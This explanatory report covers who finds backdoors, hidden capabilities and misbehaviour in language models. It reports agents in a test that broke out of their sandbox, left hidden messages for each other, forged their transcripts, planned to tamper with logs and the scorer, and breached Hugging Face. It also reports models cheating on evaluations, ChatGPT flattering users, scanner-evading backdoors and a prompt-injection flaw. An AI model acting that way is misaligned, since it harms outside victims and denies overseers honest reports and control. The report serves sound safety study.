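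The best team scored −33.4, about 91% of the way from the score with no trigger to the score with the real triggers. The runner-up scored −29.7 and recovered one trigger exactly, ILoveAppleJuice, and another except for its final exclamation mark. Five of the 12 teams got less than a quarter of the way, and one of those scored slightly worse than if it had submitted nothing.

The two best teams used a shortcut that real examiners would rarely have. All five models were trained from the same Llama 2 model, and training on a trigger changes the numbers that represent the trigger's tokens (pieces of text). The teams compared the models to see which tokens' numbers had changed most. The winners narrowed 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models. Entrants had other help too. They knew that every model had a trigger. The organisers had put the triggers in a quarter of the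 training examples to make the backdoors strong, and a month before the deadline they revealed that the triggers had no spaces and that some were readable English.

For one model, the winners found a string that worked better than the planted trigger and shared no text with it. An examiner can therefore prove that a model is unsafe without finding the attacker's trigger. If the developer then blocks only the string the examiner found, the attacker's trigger will still work.

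The trading firm Jane Street set a harder test in February 2026. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and in a warm-up model about a hundredth of the size. Entrants had all the weights, according to one entrant's account, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. Few people can run models that large, so Jane Street also provided an interface that returned the large models' answers and activations.

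*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports that about 15 of roughly 100 entrants found the trigger in the warm-up model, three found the trigger in the first large model, and nobody found the other two. The warm-up model wrote out the golden ratio in words when it saw the first 15 digits of pi. When the first large model saw a grid of dots and letter O's, it treated the grid as a position in the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation in which cells live or die by fixed rules, and worked out the next position.

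*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how an astrophysicist discovered the grid trigger. He spent about a month studying prompts and activations without success. On the last day, he subtracted the weights of the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 from those of the altered model and listed the pieces of text most closely associated with the difference. Pieces containing the letter O, often with a dot, appeared repeatedly. He gave the list to Google's Gemini, which suggested what the pattern might be after a few rounds. When he typed in a small grid, the model calculated the next position, while the second large model responded as if he were drawing a diamond.

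He could do this only because DeepSeek had published a clean version to subtract. The method suits altered copies of well-known models, like the Qwen model in which ProjectDiscovery hid its backdoor. If someone at DeepSeek had planted a backdoor in the original model, or someone else had introduced one by poisoning the training data, there would be no clean version to compare it with.

Jane Street's puzzle also produced many false discoveries. Kruger announced in March that he had solved all three large models, and another entrant congratulated him. When Jane Street released its results in May, he wrote that he had been wrong about all three. His main evidence was that each model repeated "I hate you" 100 times after he used his supposed trigger, but the models were only following his role-play prompts. He had also seen the dots and O's when he compared the weights, but dismissed them as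 noise. Other entrants reported jailbreaks, sudden switches to German, and replies that identified the model as Claude, according to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

Jane Street could correct these mistakes because it had the answers. In a real attack, only the attacker would have them, and a convincing false report might stand for years and draw people away from the real trigger. A crowd searching for backdoors therefore needs strict checks on reported finds, such as trying the supposed trigger on similar models that should not respond to it.

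### Scanners

A scanner that works automatically would make it less important who does the searching. Microsoft researchers built one, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe in detail. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the trigger, and it has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, so the model invents a message of its own. It does this with 510 different settings, and memorised examples often come out, trigger included.
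2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt has little connection to the string inside the model, the model becomes unusually certain of its next words, and the answer changes.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious strings and checks whether any of them greatly changes what the model writes.

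The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models that had been given a trigger for repeating "I hate you" and found 36 of the backdoors. They also found five of the six backdoors in models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When it missed a backdoor, the trigger was usually missing from the list of recurring strings or ranked outside the top ten. The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because part of one often activates the backdoor. In one very small model, a single piece of the trigger worked about half the time.

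These results are good, but the test was fairly easy. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves, and the triggers were fixed phrases. They say that a trigger that depends on context could be harder to find, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses. To recognise the insecure-code backdoors, the researchers counted security flaws in the code the model wrote, so they needed some idea of what the backdoor might do. Thirteen clean models are also too few to show how often false alarms occur. If the true rate were 1%, scanning 200,000 clean models on Hugging Face would produce 2,000 false alarms.

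*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a different backdoor, which responded to messages obsessed with a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. This suggests that a theme is harder to extract than a fixed phrase, though the test did not cover Microsoft's whole scanner.

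An attacker who knows how a scanner works can design a backdoor to evade it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a scanner that reads a model's weights without running the model. On two small models, it correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker avoided altering the parts of the model that the scanner relied on, it found none of 16 backdoors, and they worked as well as before. The triggers still left traces in the weights, so a better scanner might catch them, though attackers could then adapt again.

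The table compares these tests. In all of them someone knew the right answer.

| Test | Who searched | What they had | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 contest | 12 teams | Five models with a shared origin | One trigger exactly, and close substitutes for others |
| Jane Street's puzzle | About 100 entrants | Weights, activations and a clean original | One of three triggers in large models |
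| Microsoft's scanner | The team that built it | Weights | 41 of 47 backdoors |
| Weight-reading method, ordinary attacker | Whoever built it | Weights | 14 of 14 |
| Weight-reading method, attacker who adapts | Whoever built it | Weights | None of 16 |

The results seem to depend more on how hard the attacker tried to hide the trigger than on whether a crowd or a team looked for it. The researchers who searched for fixed phrases they had planted themselves did best. Jane Street's entrants, who had not planted the backdoors, missed two of three. In the sandbagging game, where one team tried to make the altered models hard to spot, experts with access to the models' internals also did badly.

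None of the rows covers a confidential review of a closed model, because outside evaluators have had little or no white-box access to closed models. Microsoft's scanner needs word probabilities and some of a model's internals, which the public can get for open-weight models but not for most closed ones.

Keeping their scanners secret may give confidential reviewers one advantage, because an attacker can download a public scanner and keep adjusting a backdoor until the scanner no longer finds it. But outsiders can't check how well a secret scanner works, and this matters because scanners can miss backdoors. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* offers a prize for finding one hidden trigger among seven small models, and reports that every published scanner its organiser could run on them missed it. A couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the one with the trigger.

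### DeepSeek's insecure code

In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the surrounding text, ran each combination five times, and scored the 30,250 answers from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). It also ran the same prompts on other leading models for comparison, Uren (2025) explained in a Lawfare newsletter.

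Without the sensitive words, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, according to HEAL Security. The words could raise that rate by about half, to roughly 28%. In an example from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, R1 wrote payment code that contained passwords or similar secrets, handled users' data insecurely and wasn't valid PHP, the language requested. R1's output still included a claim that the code followed PayPal's best practices.

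CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had sabotaged R1 by training it to write insecure code. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code when prompts touch on topics China considers politically* quotes CrowdStrike's preferred explanation, emergent misalignment, in which training a model in one narrow area unexpectedly makes it behave badly in others. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line, and the model may have come to associate certain words with something bad and then done worse work when they appeared. SecurityBrief UK reported that CrowdStrike stressed the code was less secure only on average. A saboteur would want the trigger to work nearly every time, so the size of the effect fits emergent misalignment better than sabotage.

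A more mundane possibility is that small changes to a prompt often affect the code a model writes. One Jane Street entrant tested an altered DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1. Adding "Hello." to its standing instructions made it write a less secure password check, while adding "bananas" did not, and neither word was the planted trigger. CrowdStrike tried to rule this explanation out by adding politically neutral details to some prompts, which is the right kind of control.

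Chance may also explain part of the largest effects if CrowdStrike picked out the worst wordings. Each of the 121 versions was tested 250 times. If every version had a true rate of 19% and the tests were independent, the highest result would still probably be around 25%. That is below 28%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole 50% increase.

CrowdStrike needed only the model's outputs to find the effect, and could have found a similar one in a closed model. The public weights are more useful for explaining it, because other researchers could fine-tune away R1's political training and check whether the insecure code disappears too. An independent replication would be useful because CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits from publicity about insecure AI.

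### Backdoors that may be impossible to detect

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a backdoor can escape every scanner anyone could run if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

Their simpler construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to the model. If the input contains a valid signature, the model does what the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. An examiner who sees only outputs could test inputs for years without finding a valid signature. The method works for any model, but someone with the weights might notice the added check.

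The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple models in which one layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker leaves the training data alone and chooses numbers for this layer that look random but contain a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can make a small change to an input and get a different answer. An examiner could tell the attacker's numbers from truly random ones only by solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

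The full-access proof applies only to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, that are trained in this particular way. It doesn't cover the large language models behind ChatGPT or Claude. The attacker must also control the random numbers used in training, which a stranger can't do by publishing documents on the web. The proof relies on unproven cryptographic assumptions, though much of internet security depends on similar ones. An evaluator present during training could insist that the random numbers come from a source the developer doesn't control, but someone who downloads the finished weights can't check that afterwards.

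An attacker who only poisons training data probably can't get this kind of protection. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the model has to learn from examples which inputs count as triggers. If it learns the rule from 1,000 inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, a defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the model won't learn it either, and the attack fails. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted this kind of reconstruction.

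The defender still has to get the examples, which the weights don't provide. An investigation after an attack might produce some, but an examiner who has never seen the backdoor work may have none. Kaneko's result therefore helps most once someone already knows that a model has a backdoor, while the examiners of a new model are trying to find out whether it has one.

A clean scan is weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor when attackers know how to evade the scanner. For example, a company might think there is a 20% chance that a downloaded model has a backdoor, then run Microsoft's scanner and find nothing. If the scanner catches 41 in 47 backdoored models, as it did in the tests, the company should lower its estimate to about 3%. If half of all attackers know how to evade the scanner completely, the estimate should fall only to about 12%, and if all of them do, it should stay at 20%.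 Access to the weights makes the scan possible, which is an advantage over testing outputs alone. But neither public reviewers nor an expert team can know how many attackers can evade it, so neither can certify that a model has no backdoor.

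## Who found unexpected capabilities and behaviour

Unlike a backdoor, which an attacker has to hide, a capability can go unnoticed simply because no one has yet prompted the model in the right way. A model may also start doing something that no one thought to look for. The first people to notice have included government testers, ordinary users and the victim of an attack.

### Why testers miss capabilities

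A model's score on a test depends partly on what the testers give it to work with. A model asked to find a flaw in a program gives them a guess if they accept its first reply. With a debugger, which shows what a program is doing as it runs, the model can try an input, see what happened and try again.

In June 2024 Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software, got much higher scores on CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, than Meta had reported when it published them. Project Zero gave models already on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a debugger, a way to browse the code, and room to reason before answering. On the tests that ask for an input that overflows a program's memory, the best score rose from 0.05 out of 1 to 1.00. On a harder group of tests, it rose from 0.24 to 0.76. The team needed only black-box access and didn't retrain any model.

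Some of the gain came from counting a test as passed if any of up to 20 attempts worked. By the formula for many searchers, a model that succeeds 14% of the time will succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 95% of the time. This is a fair way to score attacks on software, since an attacker can see which attempt crashed the program. It would be less fair for poison recipes, because most people couldn't tell which of the 20 was right.

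An estimate of a model's capabilities may also become too low after release, even if nobody changes the weights. UK AISI says new tests might be needed if the developer connects the model to web search, lets it read longer documents or starts selling fine-tuning, or if outsiders publish methods that get better results from it.

Users greatly outnumber testers and try far more combinations of models and tools, so they might be the first to find most of the gains in capability that these combinations produce. But some tests cost more than volunteers can pay. A tester interviewed in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) wanted to measure whether models can exploit unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy details of such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million.

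Even a thorough test may not predict how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary more as testers move from a single model to a model with tools, and then to many models working together.

### What private evaluators found first

In April 2026, UK AISI tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and UK AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which no model UK AISI had previously tested had done even once. The simulated network had no staff defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be a harder target.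 Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

The public couldn't have found this result first, because Anthropic had withheld the model because of its hacking ability. Anthropic already knew about that ability, so the result didn't surprise the company much. It mostly gave outsiders a reason to believe what Anthropic was already saying.

UK AISI's result on GPT-6 Astra was more surprising because nobody had asked the model to do what it did. The institute tested a pre-release version in a simulation, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the victim will later install. The model completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). GPT-5.6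 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

Ordinary users would have struggled to find this behaviour. They get the model with its filters on, and few of them have a simulated network to test it in. Running the experiment on real systems would have meant attacking them. For the same reasons, the 29.2% figure doesn't measure how often customers would see such behaviour. The institute's findings came out on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began giving customers the model.

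Private evaluators sometimes can't get a reliable estimate even with deep access. In an evaluation dated 26 June 2026, METR worked in partnership with OpenAI, with unusually deep access, to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated so much that METR didn't consider the result reliable.

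Cheating makes a model's success rate hard to measure. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 50% if the testers count cheating as failure, 70% if they count it as success and 62.5% if they leave out those 20 tasks. Access to the model's reasoning can help the testers recognise the cheating, but they can't learn from it how many of the 20 tasks the model would have solved honestly. They could close the loopholes and rerun the tasks, but a model that is good at cheating may find new loopholes.

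### ChatGPT starts to flatter its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. Within days, users were posting examples of its absurd praise. In one widely shared example, the model congratulated someone who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse.

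In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how it had missed a model update's sycophancy, or tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their main concern was its tone and style. OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy. It released the update on the strength of the favourable results despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

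The trial users were unlikely to catch the sycophancy because people tend to like praise, and someone who sees one flattering answer may think it is just a good answer. The problem becomes obvious when thousands of people compare their answers and find that the model flatters all of them. OpenAI had also begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it suspected that this had weakened whatever had been keeping the sycophancy in check.

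OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the flattery. The next day it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

This was a success for a large public that could see only the model's outputs. Published weights would have added little, since the flaw was plain in ordinary conversations. The experts had noticed before the release that something was wrong, but they had no measurement to weigh against the good test results. The public supplied one within a weekend, through a large number of embarrassing screenshots.

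### The attack on Hugging Face

Nobody found out in advance that OpenAI's agents would carry out an attack in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. To measure the models' full ability, it had also switched off the filters that customers get. Most of the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

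The agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's network. They used it to leave one another messages, then exploited its flaws to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and downloaded four of its private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator access across several clusters of machines.

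OpenAI had several chances to notice what was coming. The table follows the dates in its report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | One agent, trying to reach the internet for a task it couldn't otherwise do, left a file in Artifactory. Others began leaving notes there. | The report mentions no response. |
| By 26 May | They used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. | An internal team saw some of the messages and some forbidden internet access. |
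| 26–27 June | They gained administrator access to Artifactory. | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test didn't have to stop. |
| 4–7 July | Their activity overloaded Artifactory and made it unavailable. | Staff took the compromised system offline, blocked some routes and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. |
| 8–13 July | They built a new message board, reached the internet again and attacked Hugging Face. | OpenAI did not detect the attack. |
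| 19–20 July | They took over more of OpenAI's own systems. | An alert led staff to evidence of the attack on Hugging Face. |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether any of its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI asked Hugging Face, which had been investigating the same attack, to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

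So the victim's own security staff made the discovery, without access to the model and without knowing that an OpenAI model was involved. Anthropic later searched the records of more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models had reached real organisations' systems. Two of the organisations it managed to contact hadn't noticed, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. If most victims are like those two, some incidents will be discovered only when a developer searches its own records.

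OpenAI's employees had better access than any outside evaluator and more than two months of warnings. According to Axios' summary of the report in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several of these signs and failed to act on them. On 27 June the on-call staff understood that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages, but OpenAI says the significance wasn't apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response. Someone needed to treat the messages as a serious finding and insist on stopping the test, and more access would not have helped much.

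### What METR's inquiry added

OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

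The inquiry also changed the explanation of why the agents did it. Early accounts, including one in Fortune (2026), said that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

According to its account, many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. To pass, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of secret data it was supposed to obtain by breaking into a program. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check that they had obtained it properly. So they set out to fake a legitimate success, and considered replacing the target program, tampering with the logs and interfering with the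 scorer itself. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work.

The agents attacked another company to get around a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never built. If METR is right, the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

METR also found that the agents had developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they actually ran. It found successful fakes, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Future investigators will have to check that transcripts, their main source of evidence, are genuine, and public readers of a published transcript would have even less to check it against.

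The inquiry also benefited from extra time. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. The investigators had assumed that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages was a stage of some project, but on the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one directing much of the work. A two-day inquiry would have left that mistake in the report. Even with six days, the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and they used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

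According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full inquiry into such an incident should first establish what the agents did, how their reasoning developed and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators should then look for the causes in the model's training and ask whether the developer's fixes would deal with them. METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

By that standard, the August inquiry did a good part of the first job but very little of the second. Its scope excluded the incidents during training in May and OpenAI's planned fixes. According to OpenAI's own report, the internal model was training during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. This is a clue about the cause, because training may have rewarded the model for doing both, but no outsider has been able to check.

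### Could a test of the finished model have caught it?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) claims that testing a finished model could not have caught incidents like this one. Apollo gives three reasons why such tests are insufficient. Some of the worst risks arise while a developer is using a model internally, often long before release. Many of these risks depend on the controls around the model as much as on the model itself. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

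METR had argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that tests before release make sense for products such as cars and toys, where the main risk is to the consumer. An unsold car is unlikely to hurt anyone outside the factory. The Hugging Face attack happened inside a developer, during a test, and mainly involved a model that was never going to be released, so an inspection just before release could not have prevented it.

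The claim is weaker if it means that a finished model would not have revealed the tendency behind the attack. In July, Apollo Research had made a more cautious argument about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer doesn't share. It argued in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that a finished model can scheme undetected only if it is both good at choosing when to misbehave and too obscure in its reasoning for examiners to interpret.

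The agents in July met neither condition. They wrote out their plans in reasoning that people could read. When one agent found the others, it wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". In early July, agents in the same test had made so many requests that they knocked out a server. The agents may not have been scheming in Apollo's sense, but behaviour this visible should be easier to detect than scheming.

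METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June, found that the model cheated a great deal. On the same day, agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory. An outside evaluation had thus already found a tendency to cheat in one of the two models that later took part in the attack, but it hadn't shown what would happen when hundreds of agents with that tendency could talk to one another.

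Behaviour that is rare in any one agent but spreads quickly among many is very hard to catch in a small test. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and a single one of them set up the main message board. More than 50 others found it and joined within a few hours. If one agent in 10,000 would set up such a board, an evaluator who ran 100 agents would have about a 1% chance of seeing it happen, while a company that ran 20,000 would have about an 86% chance.

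So Apollo is right about the tests that outside evaluators usually get to run, which involve about a week with a model that is nearly ready for release. "Could not have caught" goes too far, because a much bigger test of GPT-5.6 Sol, with a shared network and some impossible tasks, might have worked. But someone would have had to think of it first. (Apollo is also arguing for work that it wants to do itself.)

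Publishing the weights could not have prevented the attack either. Developers publish weights after training and testing a model, and by then this attack would have been over. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that the attack involved no publicly available version of a model. The same was true of an incident OpenAI disclosed a day earlier, in which an unreleased model got onto the internet against instructions and posted its test results publicly. Several causes of the attack weren't in the weights. The agents shared a password for Artifactory, the software had unknown flaws, and some tasks were impossible.

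OpenAI could have published the internal model early so that the public could look for problems, but that would have given everyone a persistent hacking model without filters. Published weights would be more useful afterwards, because researchers could run many copies together, change the tasks, and find out which conditions lead to cooperation and which lead to an attack.

Apollo proposes letting outsiders examine a model during training. They would test unfinished versions, read samples of the training data, and review how the developer responded to warning signs. This material would have included the notes that agents left in May. An outside team might still have overlooked them, as most people at OpenAI did, or seen them and failed to persuade anyone. But the team's only job would have been to ask what the notes meant, while OpenAI's on-call staff had a test to keep running.

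Some evidence on this may come soon. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other organisations that will give them access to its training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months, and one claim it will assess is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use.

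### Estimating the worst case before publishing weights

The developer of an open-weight model has to consider what other people could turn it into. OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Eric Wallace and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could and measured the result.

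They called the method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in which it could write and run code. They then compared the retrained versions with other models on tests of dangerous ability.

The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it would add at most a little to what people could already do in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

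OpenAI's attempt to make its open-weight model dangerous is a much better basis for deciding whether to release it than a test of its refusals, which anyone can remove. The result is still only an estimate of the worst case, and it depends on the researchers' skill. They had a great deal of computing power and knew the model well, but attackers will have more time and can use tools and training methods that didn't exist in August 2025. Project Zero's experiment shows how much changing only the tools can raise a score.

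Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR and other outside experts to review its method. OpenAI says outside evaluators had run their own tests on early versions of GPT-5, a closed model. For gpt-oss, METR and the others commented on OpenAI's work instead of repeating the training, which would have been expensive. OpenAI reports in its safety document for the model that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. METR dates its summary of the review 23 October, about 11 weeks after the model became available for anyone to download.

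A review of this kind can reveal a gap in a method, such as not letting the model make several attempts. It is less likely to reveal that the training went badly and produced a weaker model than it should have, because someone would have to repeat the training to be confident of that.

No one seems to have published an attempt to repeat OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, so later public work has neither confirmed nor refuted OpenAI's estimate. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions a separate evaluation of the larger gpt-oss model, but this was part of METR's general capability testing and did not repeat the fine-tuning. Cisco's tests of open-weight models included an OpenAI model, but they measured how easily a model can be jailbroken, and a jailbroken model may still be unable to do the dangerous task. Outsiders also can't repeat the biology experiment exactly, because OpenAI, with good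 reason, did not publish its training material on biological threats.

The public could refute an estimate like this more easily than it could confirm one. A single retrained version of gpt-oss that clearly beat o3 at a dangerous task would show that OpenAI had set the worst case too low. If no such version appears, that is only weak evidence that OpenAI was right, because nobody knows how much the public has searched. Stronger open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, have since come out, so attackers and researchers now have less reason to spend time on gpt-oss.

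## What happens after a flaw is found

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it or people learn to avoid it. To repair it, the finder has to tell the developer, the developer has to fix it, and the fix has to reach the copies of the model that people use. Closed and open-weight models differ most in this last step.

### A flaw in a closed product

In June 2026 the security company Zenity Labs told OpenAI about a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which do office work on employees' behalf. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw*, the tool for building these agents obeyed instructions contained in a web link. An attacker could send such a link to an employee who was logged in and had connected an email account. If the employee clicked it, the tool would build an agent with the employee's access, stop it from asking for approval, and have it take orders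 from the attacker's emails. OpenAI accepted the report within a day and fixed the flaw within three. (The dates SecurityWeek gives, 4 and 8 June, are four days apart.)

The flaw was in web software around the model, and that software runs on OpenAI's servers, so one change protected every customer without anyone having to install anything or know about the problem. A closed developer can replace the model itself in the same way, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day.

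Users can't refuse such a change, which is sometimes a disadvantage. OpenAI used the same control to give everyone the flattering update and later to withdraw it. Repairs can also hinder legitimate work, since a common repair for a jailbreak is a stricter filter. When Hugging Face was investigating the July attack, leading closed models refused to help reconstruct it because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). The company instead used a Chinese open-weight model, run on its own machines, to work through more than 17,000 log entries.

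### A flaw in published weights

To stop R1 from writing less secure code when a prompt mentions Tibet, DeepSeek could retrain the model and publish new weights. But a company already running R1 would keep using the old weights until someone there heard about the new ones, downloaded and tested them, and switched. If the company had fine-tuned R1 on its own documents, it would have to fine-tune the new weights too. Other companies might not realise they were affected, because they use a model that someone else built from R1 and renamed. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few open-weight models underlie many products, one unrepaired flaw can make many of those products fail together.

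Some users of open-weight models pay a hosting company to run the model, and the company can install a repair for all its customers at once. But nobody has a good estimate of how many copies would get the repair. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, say that it is hard to track where these models spread and how people use them.

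Withdrawing a model is even harder once people have downloaded it. Casper and colleagues contrast GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could withdraw a bad version of GPT-4o, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing copies of gpt-oss-120b.

In 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded copies to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft hadn't reported a flaw in the model, so the copies may have done no harm. But if the test had later revealed a serious problem, deleting the original would not have removed those copies.

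A hosting site can stop new downloads from its own pages. In 2026 Hugging Face disabled a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that removes personal details from text. The fake included a script that stole data from browsers and cryptocurrency wallets. It reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated that number, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). Disabling the page couldn't protect people who had already run the script, so they needed a warning.

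### Who controls the copy

A repair to an open-weight model works only if the person who controls the copy wants it. Someone whose model has a backdoor that leaks passwords will want the repaired version, but someone using a gap in the model's safeguards to plan cyberattacks will keep the old one.

Suppose 1,000 honest organisations and ten criminal groups use a model. The developer repairs a flaw in three days. If the model is closed, everyone gets the repair at once. If it is open-weight, half of the honest organisations install the repair immediately and the other half never do.

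| After the third day | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A backdoor leaks the user's passwords: honest organisations still exposed | 0 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| A gap in the safeguards helps users plan cyberattacks: criminal groups that can still exploit it | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

With the backdoor, the open-weight repair is slow and incomplete but well worth having. Without any repair, the honest organisations would be exposed for a total of 30,000 days over a 30-day period. The closed repair would cut this total to 3,000 and the open-weight repair to 16,500. A publicity campaign that raised adoption to 90% would cut the open-weight total to 5,700.

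The same campaign would do nothing about the gap in the safeguards. Even if every honest organisation installed the repair, all ten criminal groups would still have the old version. New criminals could get it too, as long as someone was sharing copies. They wouldn't need much skill, because one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else, as Tse and colleagues point out.

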